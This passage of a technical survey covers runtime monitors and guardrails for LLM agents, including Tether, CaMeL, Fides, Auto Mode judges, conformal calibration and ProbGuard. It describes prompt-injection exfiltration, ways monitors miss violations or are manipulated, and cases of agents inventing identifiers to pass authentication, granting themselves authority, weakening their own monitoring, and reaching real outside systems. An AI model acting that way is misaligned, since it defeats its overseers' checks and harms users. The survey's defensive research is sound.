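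Kekatos and colleagues say detection is low because the harm lies mostly in what a text says. A monitor that records only that the agent sent a message cannot tell good advice from dangerous advice. This is surely part of the explanation, but I would not treat 23.6% as the most that structural rules can detect. Of the original 569 records, 414 are prompt-injection cases, which typically involve a tool call that some rule could forbid. In another record, the agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. The general rules missed it, but a rule written for permanent access caught it.

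A monitor can also use a language model to interpret the text. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, trained a small model to keep security notes on a run and judge each call against them. In one STAC attack, the agent finds a strategy document, looks up an outside contact and is about to email the document. The monitor has noted that the document is confidential and that the contact works for a possible competitor, so it blocks the email. On held-out tasks, the monitor reduced the success rate of STAC attacks from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks, though there were only 18 of these. Because the judgements come from a trained model, they are not guaranteed to be correct.

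### Recorded agents cannot react

A replay does not show how an agent would react to being blocked, so the benign firing rate does not measure how much harmless work a gate would prevent. *AgentGuard* (2026) examined live runs of a coding agent with 15 learned guardrails. In 55 of 300 runs, an intervention kept the agent from finishing harmless work that it could otherwise have done.

Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that refusals might do more damage than they should because a model trained on few histories that contain a refusal is in an unfamiliar situation after one. Its next mistake then takes it further from the histories it was trained on. If it errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ per step in such situations, a standard result about imitation learning allows the number of mistakes over $T$ steps to grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. None of the 38 studies in their survey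 tested this hypothesis.

Recorded attackers cannot react either. Li and colleagues warn that good results on fixed copies of their chains are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who notices the refusal and plans a new route. Measuring either reaction requires new runs with the gate in place, as in Ray's paired experiment.

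## When the monitor's events do not match what the agent does

Like a monitor in a replay, a live gate checks only the events that reach it. If it enforces rule A perfectly, no `transfer` event occurs without an earlier event approving that payee and amount. But the user wants no money to leave the account without approval. Enforcing the rule ensures this only if every way of moving money produces a `transfer` event and every approval event comes from an approval the user actually gave.

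So the guarantee depends on the event abstraction, the mapping from what the agent really does to the events the monitor receives.

### Reporting too much and reporting too little

Let $r$ be a real run, with all its effects on files, accounts and people, and let $\alpha(r)$ be the trace of events that the monitor receives. A soundness proof shows that $\alpha(r)$ belongs to the policy $P$. If $G$ is the set of real runs the user would accept, the proof protects the user only if

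$$\alpha(r) \in P \Rightarrow r \in G.$$

Nothing in the theory of enforcement supplies this implication. Someone has to establish it by studying the tools.

When it is unclear what a call did, the abstraction can over-approximate by including effects that may not have happened, or under-approximate by omitting effects that did happen. Which error is safe depends on how the rule uses the event.

| Kind of event | Reported but did not happen | Happened but not reported |
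|---|---|---|
| Can break or tighten a rule (transfer, upload, revocation) | False alarm | Unnoticed violation |
| Gives permission (approval, authentication) | Unnoticed violation | False alarm |

An abstraction should therefore over-report transfers and under-report approvals. Counting a Slack invitation as an approval, as the word list did, is the dangerous error in the second row.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes two assumptions about its monitor, FORGE. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives must accurately describe the events and their dependencies. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others. When a model produces a call, FORGE links it to every message in the model's history, because nobody can tell which messages the model used. Some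 of these links may be unnecessary and cause FORGE to refuse a call it should allow, but leaving out a real one would hide part of the history from the policy.

Caution of this kind also stops agents from completing some harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, FORGE's policy reduced the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, that share was 33.2%. Spurious links may not account for the whole loss, because the policies also forbid some flows that tasks need.

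Even an abstraction that reports every effect can get the timing or the names wrong. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) describes a shield for a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations and shares casualty records. One call can make several facts true at once, and if the monitor gives each fact its own time step, every time limit in the policy drifts without any error message. The shield also looked up the authority to share a record under two different names, depending on which tool the agent used. Handwritten tests missed this, but randomly generated ones exposed it immediately because the shield refused all 33 harmless runs that depended on the lookup.

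### Typed calls, shell commands and free text

The email assistant's `transfer` tool is easy to monitor because it has only one relevant effect and its arguments name the account and the amount. A gate can therefore allow or block the call before any money moves.

A shell command is much harder to check. The command `python tidy.py` might rename the user's photos or upload them, and a gate that checks only the command's text cannot distinguish the two cases.

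*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes one way around this problem. The agent writes its programs in Scala 3, and before a program runs, the compiler checks what that program may access. The paper also notes that a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and hosts, does not stop the program from leaking data between two resources it may legitimately use, because that leak never crosses the sandbox's boundary.

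Free text causes a different problem. A gate can compare an email's recipient, which is a typed field, with a list, but the body is free text and may contain a recipe or the user's medical history. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system permits email at all, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data out in a plausible message. MENTOR uses a labelling model to turn such text into events, so the events are only as reliable as that model.

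### Tether: running a command before deciding

*Tether*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, handles shell commands by running them first and deciding afterwards. For each command, the system does the following:

1. It starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or contact another machine. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
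3. It infers abstract actions from this record. There are eleven of them, including reading, copying or deleting a file, uploading a file to a host and gaining administrator privileges.
4. It checks the actions against the policy and updates its security labels.
5. If the policy permits every action, it applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

The labels carry the history. In the simplest version each file is either Public or Sensitive. Let $\lambda(f)$ be the label of file $f$, and let $c$ be the strictest label of anything that has entered the model's context. If $\sqcup$ picks the stricter of two labels, the main updates, slightly simplified, are

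$$\begin{aligned}
\text{read } f: &\quad c := c \sqcup \lambda(f)\\
\text{write } f: &\quad \lambda(f) := \lambda(f) \sqcup c\\
\text{copy } f \text{ to } g: &\quad \lambda(g) := \lambda(f).
\end{aligned}$$

Copying a file does not change $c$, because the file's contents never reach the model. This way of marking data and everything derived from it is called taint tracking.

The paper's example involves a sensitive list of a company's servers and a harmless status report. The agent is allowed to upload public files to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but not the server list.

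| Command | Inferred action | Report's label before | Report's label after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Upload of the report to GitHub | Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy the server list over the report | Copy of the list to the report | Public | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Upload of the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule based on the command alone could distinguish them. The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate files, while a report copied from a public template stays public.

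Rules over a log of past events have more trouble here. Dogwood, an Amazon tool, evaluates temporal rules over earlier tool calls, but it has no recursion, so an author must write out each chain of copies as a separate pattern. With $m$ kinds of copying action and chains of up to $k$ copies, that takes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns, or 120 for three kinds of action and chains of up to four. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list, but it would also block the report copied from the public template.

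The copy update shows again that extra events are not always harmless. Copying a public file over a sensitive one lowers the overwritten file's label, which is correct if the old contents are gone. If the command only appended text to the file, recording it as a copy would lower the label even though the sensitive contents remained. Tether therefore uses a separate append action, which combines the labels of the old and new contents.

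### What the disposable copy can delay

Unlike an edit automaton, Tether can hold back a command's file changes even when the command needs their results. The command can write a file, read it back and continue while the real disk remains unchanged.

Network requests have no such layer. The proxy holds each request, checks the actions inferred so far and then forwards or drops it. If the command breaks a rule after Tether has forwarded a request, Tether can still discard the file changes, but it cannot take the request back.

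Tether uses the delay to find out what a command does, so it can judge a script by its behavior instead of having to predict that behavior. It does not wait for a later event that would make the command acceptable, and the paper states that Tether enforces only safety properties.

### 100% of the attacks in scope

*Tether* replays recorded runs from two collections in which agents do ordinary work, in some runs while also pursuing a harmful side task. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in production-like environments. The paper compares its system with Auto Mode, the language-model reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent. Auto Mode ran on Claude Sonnet 5 with either its default instructions or the text of Tether's policy.

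| Collection | Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% (199 of 199) | 2.3% (5 of 218) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% (145 of 145) | 5.0% (69 of 1,372) |
| | Auto Mode, default | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| | Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

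On LinuxArena the choice is closer than it looks from the 100% figure. Auto Mode with the policy missed two harmful runs but flagged about a third as many harmless runs. It did not catch attacks hidden inside scripts in either set-up, although tracing would be expected to help most with those attacks.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that were not part of the task, and seven from contact with undeclared hosts. The paper regards these 57 refusals as correct under the policy. The other 17 came from over-approximation. A command that searches every file on the machine opens the secret ones too, so Tether has to treat them as read by the agent.

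These figures cover only runs whose actions all ran in the foreground and could be captured by the tracer and described with the eleven abstract actions. The paper estimates that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would need a monitor that understands content, for example because the agent puts harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block background processes and database use, but it cannot yet follow data through them, and a blanket block would also stop harmless work that needs a database.

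It is unclear whether these percentages cover all replayable runs or only those outside the main test. The paper also does not report how many runs the researchers dropped because replay failed. Either way, Tether blocked every attack in a selected group. The researchers had also refined the policy using traces from the benchmarks, so I expect more false alarms on unfamiliar work.

### What the Lean proofs cover

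The policy used in the test has 24 rules, and the researchers proved seven properties of it in Lean. One is that if a run starts with no data labelled Secret in the model's context, none will ever enter it. The proofs hold for every starting state that meets their assumptions and for every sequence of permitted abstract actions, however long. They are useful because rules can interact in ways their author did not expect.

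Tether's theorems do not establish that the abstract actions match the system calls. Its guarantee also relies on the operating system, the tracer, the network proxy and the software that infers the actions. If the inference misses a copy, the label stays Public and the monitor allows the upload, even though every theorem still holds. Likewise, if nobody labels a password file Secret at the start, the theorem about Secret data does not protect it.

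The researchers tested the unproved part by fuzzing it with many generated cases. Their fuzzer generates a workflow of file operations whose correct labels it knows, carries out each operation by a randomly chosen method, and compares Tether's labels and decision with the correct ones. They also had a model try to get around the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as they fixed gaps in the tracing.

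Those gaps lay outside the proofs, so a proof about the policy could have been valid while the model succeeded 40% of the time. The 0% success rate after the last fix is encouraging, but it shows only that one model, restricted to in-scope actions, found no further gap.

### CaMeL and Fides: calls that carry their origin

Tether has to reconstruct where data went because a shell command does not declare it. Some agent designs avoid this by labeling each value with its origin from the start.

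CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), uses two language models. A privileged model, which never reads untrusted content, receives the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and documents and extracts what the program needs, such as a client's name. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function inspects the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

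With the forged invoice, the call would become "transfer 480 to N, where N comes from the text of an email" instead of just "transfer 480 to N", and a policy can refuse that even if the forgery goes undetected. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such tags formally. In its example, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address is still marked untrusted when it reaches the email tool. The calculus guarantees that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted.

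This holds only if the interpreter is correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult to make because CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features such as exceptions, which can redirect the program.

Screen clicks are a harder case because their coordinates don't identify what the agent clicked. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, including its branches, and a quarantined vision model reads the screenshots. Screen content cannot add steps to the plan, but it can affect which branch the plan takes, since that depends on the vision model's output. The design therefore adds a second check that can abort the run.

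*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. When an output combines several pieces of data, it is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

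Two rules then cover a good deal. A consequential call must rest entirely on trusted data. A call that sends data to a set of recipients $R$ is allowed only if

$$R \subseteq S,$$

where $S$ is the set of people who may read that data.

In an ordinary agent loop, one untrusted email would make the model's whole context untrusted and block every consequential call after it. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can write a call that sends the variable's contents without reading them. The decision to send is then trusted even though the message is not, and a policy can allow this while still requiring a trusted recipient.

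When the model needs information from the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept a yes-or-no answer in a consequential action, because an attacker can influence only one bit. Whether that bit is harmless depends on the question. If the email assistant asks "Is this invoice genuine?" and pays when the answer is yes, a forger can get paid by controlling that one bit.

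With suitable policies, Fides stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, every design tested, including Fides, let some practical attacks through, so the labels help only if the system acts on them. Labels on data also cannot track everything an observer might infer from the agent's choice of calls, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that tags that ignore a program's branches are insufficient for some plans.

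### Preconditions met only in form

A monitor may receive an accurate report that the agent called the authentication tool even though nobody authenticated. Sah and colleagues describe a τ-bench run in which a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to give identifying details. The agent called the identity lookup with an invented placeholder name and postcode, and the simulated tool accepted them and gave it access to an account. The trace satisfied the rule "authenticate before changing an order", and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

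This was common with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The audit found no retail run in which the model changed data before the required authentication step, but flagged 93.7% of retail runs for invented or ungrounded identifiers. (The paper's text also presents this figure as a share of safety failures, but its breakdown gives it as a share of all runs.) The share was 14.4% in airline tasks. Larger current models may well invent identifiers less often, but a monitor that accepts the call alone as proof would not detect the invented ones.

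Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session. In the example, the gate has to check the invented name and postcode, which the customer never supplied. Checking only the customer number would not be enough, because a number taken from the lookup's result would pass. Even a complete check of this kind would show only that someone typed a real customer's details, which a thief can also do.

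The agent can also grant itself the permission a rule requires. In the evacuation simulation, Kekatos and colleagues gave the agent access to the tool that grants authority to release a record. The agent granted itself that authority and then released the record, which satisfied the temporal rule. The events already included a field for who had caused them, but the monitor did not check it. After the fix, authority counts only if someone other than the agent issued it.

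### Other ways to reach the same effect

Anderson's condition that a monitor must always run applies to effects, so the monitor must run whichever tool produces the effect, and an agent often has several that can. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a casualty record without being checked against the rule about permitted locations. The rule was correct and the monitor evaluated it correctly, but calls to those tools never reached the rule. They found the three gaps through three different accidents, which they did not consider a method for finding gaps. They now run a test that tries to place a record in a forbidden location with every tool able to place one, and checks that each attempt is refused.

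That test has to be repeated whenever someone adds a tool, and it covers only the tools its author knows about. The boundary around those tools can also fail. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the supposed simulation to the internet. Monitors have also failed to meet Anderson's requirement that they be tamper-proof. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring.

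## When a rule depends on a model's judgement

Rule D forbids the email assistant from sending personal data to anyone outside the user's approved list. A gate can check the recipient against the list, but it has no exact test for whether a text contains personal data. A search for phone numbers and dates of birth would miss "my neighbour starts chemotherapy on Monday". An automated gate therefore usually relies on another language model to judge the text.

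Ray's theorem on what a gate can enforce assumes the answers to such questions are always correct. A language model is sometimes wrong, so for rule D the user gets a probability instead of a guarantee.

### Misses and false blocks

Suppose the judge gives every proposed call a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the call if $s$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. The gate can then make two kinds of error, with rates

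$$\beta(\theta) = \Pr(s < \theta \mid \text{violation}), \qquad \alpha(\theta) = \Pr(s \ge \theta \mid \text{no violation}).$$

The miss rate $\beta$ is the share of violating calls that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate $\alpha$ is the share of harmless calls that it blocks. Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false blocks.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for Auto Mode, the company's language-model reviewer. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and tends to block. A second stage reasons about the calls the first stage flags and may allow them.

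| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false blocks by a factor of about twenty and roughly tripled the misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite shared history.

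The miss rate also depends on the test cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Auto Mode missed 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands and 7% of a set of attacks designed to find its weaknesses. It did much better than human testers clicking through prompts, who missed 86% of the 1,053 commands, though they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake.

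### The judge's error trade-off curve

Suppose a simpler judge only labels emails as high, medium or low risk.

| Label | Share of violating emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 15% | 15% |
| Low | 5% | 80% |

Blocking only the high-risk emails misses 20% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. Blocking the medium-risk ones as well misses 5% of violations and blocks 20% of harmless emails. If the user accepts a 10% miss rate, the best rule blocks every high-risk email and a random two-thirds of the medium-risk ones, which blocks 15% of harmless emails.

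The high label is 16 times as common among violations as among harmless emails, so a gate should block emails with that label first. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, blocking labels in descending order of this ratio gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate. Ray writes that lowest rate as $\mathrm{roc}(\beta)$ and shows that, for a single fixed decision, no gate using the same information can do better, so extra thresholds, voting rules or other software around the judge cannot lower it.

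New information, such as a record of where the recipient's address came from, can lower the curve. More information never makes the best possible rule worse, but it may make an actual judge worse. When Anthropic also gave its judge the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge performed worse on unauthorised actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

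Small models may fail to use the extra information. Ray tested three judges on 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same call and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. The seven-billion-parameter judge scored the unauthorised case higher in 116 pairs. The three-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and scored the two cases equally in the rest, while the half-billion-parameter judge never distinguished them.

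### Errors over a long run

If a run contains $H$ violating proposals and the judge misses each one independently with probability $b$, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - (1-b)^H.$$

With a 1% miss rate and 50 violating proposals, the probability of at least one miss is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$, assuming misses are independent. Keeping that probability to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.1%.

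Fifty violating proposals would be typical of an agent that is under attack or keeps retrying. If each proposal independently has probability $q$ of breaking the rule, $qb$ replaces $b$ in the formula. With $q = 1/50$, the risk over 50 proposals is about 1%.

The result also depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. If the agent proposes the same email fifty times and the judge always gives it the same score, either every copy passes or none does, and the risk stays at 1%. Without an assumption about independence, the risk lies between 1% and 50%. Exact retries are common. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a formally verified guardrail, a small model that received no reasons for refusals made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. If an agent instead rewords the email after each refusal, the judge has another chance to approve it wrongly.

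Auto Mode limits the number of attempts by stopping the model after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But with a 17% miss rate and independent errors, three violating proposals have a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

### Conformal calibration

A developer who does not know the judge's error rates has to choose the threshold from examples. Conformal calibration does this with a provable limit on misses. The developer collects $n$ violating calls, has the judge score them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_n$. For a target miss rate $\delta$, the threshold is

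$$\hat\theta = v_k, \qquad k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor.$$

With 99 examples and a 5% target, $k = 5$, so the gate blocks every call that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. If a new violating call is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 99 examples, it has a 5% chance of being one of the five lowest of the 100 calls. It can score below the threshold and pass only if it is one of those five. Under this assumption, its chance of passing is at most 5%, however accurate the judge is.

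Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalise this to any bounded loss that never increases as the setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. Their method picks the least cautious setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \delta,$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the examples and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the next case going as badly as possible.

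For a run of $H$ calls, Ray gives each call a target of $\delta/H$, so the risks add up to at most $\delta$, whether or not the errors are independent. A 5% target over 50 calls leaves 0.1% per call, which requires at least 999 violating examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids dividing the target and could in principle work with 19 runs, but each future run, taken as a whole, must resemble the recorded ones.

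The certificate applies to the miss rate averaged over possible calibration sets as well as future calls, so a threshold set from one company's 99 examples may miss 3% of violations while another company's misses 8%. The certificate also requires exchangeability, which means that future violations must resemble the examples as closely as if someone had shuffled them together and drawn the calibration set at random.

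The certificate also does not limit false blocks. A gate that blocks everything meets any target because it misses nothing. The method produces this gate when the target is below $1/(n+1)$, because then $k = 0$ and there is no score to use as a threshold. *Learn then Bet* (2026) instead trains a monitor on whole runs and proves finite-sample bounds on both false alarms and missed detections.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, consider attacks that change individual fields of a tool call. In their tests, about 12% of fields named a target, such as the recipient or account that money goes to. A 1% error limit averaged over all fields therefore permits an error rate of up to $1\%/0.12 \approx 8\%$ in those fields. They calibrate each type of field separately, but this leaves fewer examples for each calibration.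 For credentials such as passwords, they had at most 22 examples, and the lowest error limit they could certify averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

### Twenty-three judges at a 5% target

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were user tasks and 35 were attacker goals. The judges included small open models and commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attacker goal scored higher than a randomly chosen user task 66% to 86% of the time. Each of 500 trials used half the instructions for calibration and half for testing.

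At a 5% target for missed attacks, all 23 judges ended up blocking everything. Even a perfect judge would have done so, because half of 35 is at most 18 examples, and with 18 the lowest target that can avoid blocking everything is $1/19 \approx 5.3\%$. At a looser target of 10%, the open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of user tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test does not confirm that it met the target.

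The task was also hard because the judges received only the instructions, and some attacker goals look like ordinary requests out of context. Results were better on a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls. At a 10% target, a half-billion-parameter judge still blocked everything, a three-billion-parameter judge blocked 58% of harmless calls, and a seven-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3%. Calibration can be useful when the judge suits the task and there are enough examples of violations.

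### How blocking changes the next proposal

An agent whose proposal is blocked may try something else, which the analysis so far has ignored. Ray uses a simple construction to show why runs recorded without intervention cannot predict what the agent will do then. Two agents each make two proposals, and a judge gives every proposal the same score. When nothing intervenes, each agent's first proposal is a violation half the time and its second is always harmless, so their recordings look identical. But after a block, the first agent's second proposal is still harmless, while the second agent's is a violation half the time.

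A gate that must never miss a violation has to block the first proposal from both agents. It can then let the first agent continue, but it has to block the second agent again. On average it blocks 0.5 harmless proposals per run from the first agent and 1 from the second, but nobody can tell from the recordings which agent they have.

If the developer does know how the agent responds, the best gate blocks a call when

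$$\lambda p - w(1-p) \ge \Gamma,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the call is a violation, $\lambda$ is the cost of letting a violation through and $w$ is the cost of blocking a harmless call. $\Gamma$ is the expected later cost after a block minus the expected later cost after allowing the call. If blocking has no later effects, $\Gamma$ is zero and the rule reduces to a threshold on $p$.

The best gate may also need to keep a record of the proposals it has refused. In another of Ray's small models, a refused agent's second proposal always gets the same score, but it is far more likely to be a violation if the first one scored high. At a 5% risk, a gate that also uses the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and step. DynaGuard's judge could not use earlier refusals in this way because, according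 to Anand and colleagues, it receives earlier calls that were executed but not those that were blocked.

Ray also ran a small seven-billion-parameter agent through AgentDojo under attack, with no gate and with two gates based on small judges.

| | No gate | Three-billion-parameter judge | Seven-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, of 949 runs | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
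| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this judge blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge had little effect on task completion, but its overall reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

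In the 389 paired runs, a few attacks succeeded only with the smaller judge's gate in place. The runs also tested the larger judge. With its gate, 29 attacks failed that succeeded without a gate, and 22 succeeded that failed without one. Ray treats these cases as proof that blocking redirects the agent, but the two-agent construction is a stronger argument for that claim, because some of the cases may be noise. Repeating the same tasks under the same conditions changed the number of successful attacks from 45 to 38 without a gate and from 4 to 9 with the smaller judge.

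Feedback also undermines calibration on whole runs. The method assumes that a stricter threshold never turns a safe run into an unsafe one. This holds for recorded runs, but a live agent may respond to an extra block by doing something worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

Explaining the refusal helps somewhat. In the *LEANGUARD* tests, giving agents the reason reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance.

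### When an attacker can influence the judge

An attacker who can change the context that the judge reads can make violations look more acceptable than the calibration examples did. Suppose such manipulation can raise the miss rate by at most $\bar\eta$ at any threshold. Ray proves that the calibrated gate then satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe run}) \le \min\{1,\ \delta + H\bar\eta\}.$$

With a 5% target, 50 calls and an increase of one percentage point per call, the bound is 55%. The developer can get back to 5% by calibrating each call to $\delta/H - \bar\eta$, but only if $\bar\eta$ is below 0.1%. Someone also has to establish that no allowed manipulation causes an increase larger than $\bar\eta$, and testing a few attacks cannot establish that.

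In Ray's test, one short, misleading addition to the judge's input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no detectable increase. For the eight affected judges, the tighter calibration would not work at any realistic target.

Anthropic reduces the judge's exposure to manipulation by withholding tool results and the agent's own messages, but the judge then lacks the evidence to tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. For rule D the protection is only partial, because the judge has to read the email, which may quote a stranger's text. Rules B and C do not depend on a judge, so this manipulation does not affect them.

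### ProbGuard: predicting where a run is heading

A monitor can also estimate how likely the run is to go wrong later. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It describes each moment with yes-or-no predicates for whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state.

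ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$, the estimated probability of a possible move is

$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}.$$

The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because no recording contains it. ProbGuard uses these estimates to compute the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt, so a higher $\theta$ is stricter.

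Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents most of the harm, but it also keeps the agent from doing most of its work. The warning is a better compromise, although the agent can ignore it.

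ProbGuard predicted every violation in seven simulated driving scenarios. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its longest warning was 15.84 seconds, which Dantas and colleagues consider enough for a human supervisor to act. But three of the seven warnings at that threshold were shorter than a second. The longest warning at any threshold, 38.66 seconds, came at $\theta = 0.7$, where the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%.

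ProbGuard also comes with a bound on the error of its estimates. If $P$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat P$ the estimate from the learned model, then with enough recorded runs

$$\Pr\big(|\hat P - P| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is now the chance that the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving models need 185 to 1,016 for a weaker version of the guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the bound does not cover the models they tested.

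Even with enough runs, the bound assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which fits the stove example poorly. The time predicate changes only at ten minutes, so a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, even though the second is much closer to breaking the rule. A finer set of predicates would help, but it would add states, and learning them would take more runs.

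The estimates also describe how the agent behaved in the recordings, and ProbGuard does not update them during use. A warning may change what the agent does next, and an attacker may steer it into behaviour that was rare before. A shield computed from a game avoids this problem because its model must include everything that can happen, however rarely.

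## Policies that concern several runs at once

Under rule F, what the assistant discloses about the calendar must not depend on the private reasons for busy slots. Even a judge that never misread an email could not enforce this rule exactly, because a single run doesn't show what the assistant would have disclosed if the reasons had been different.

In each of two possible runs for the same Tuesday, a colleague asks for a meeting that morning. The example is adapted from *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026).

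| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10:00 and 11:00 | 10:00 and 11:00 |
| Reason the 9:00 slot is busy | Team meeting | Job interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10:00 | 11:00 |

Both slots are free, so both offers are correct. But a colleague who knows the assistant usually offers the earliest free slot can guess from the second offer that something unusual is happening at nine.

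### Hyperproperties and k-safety

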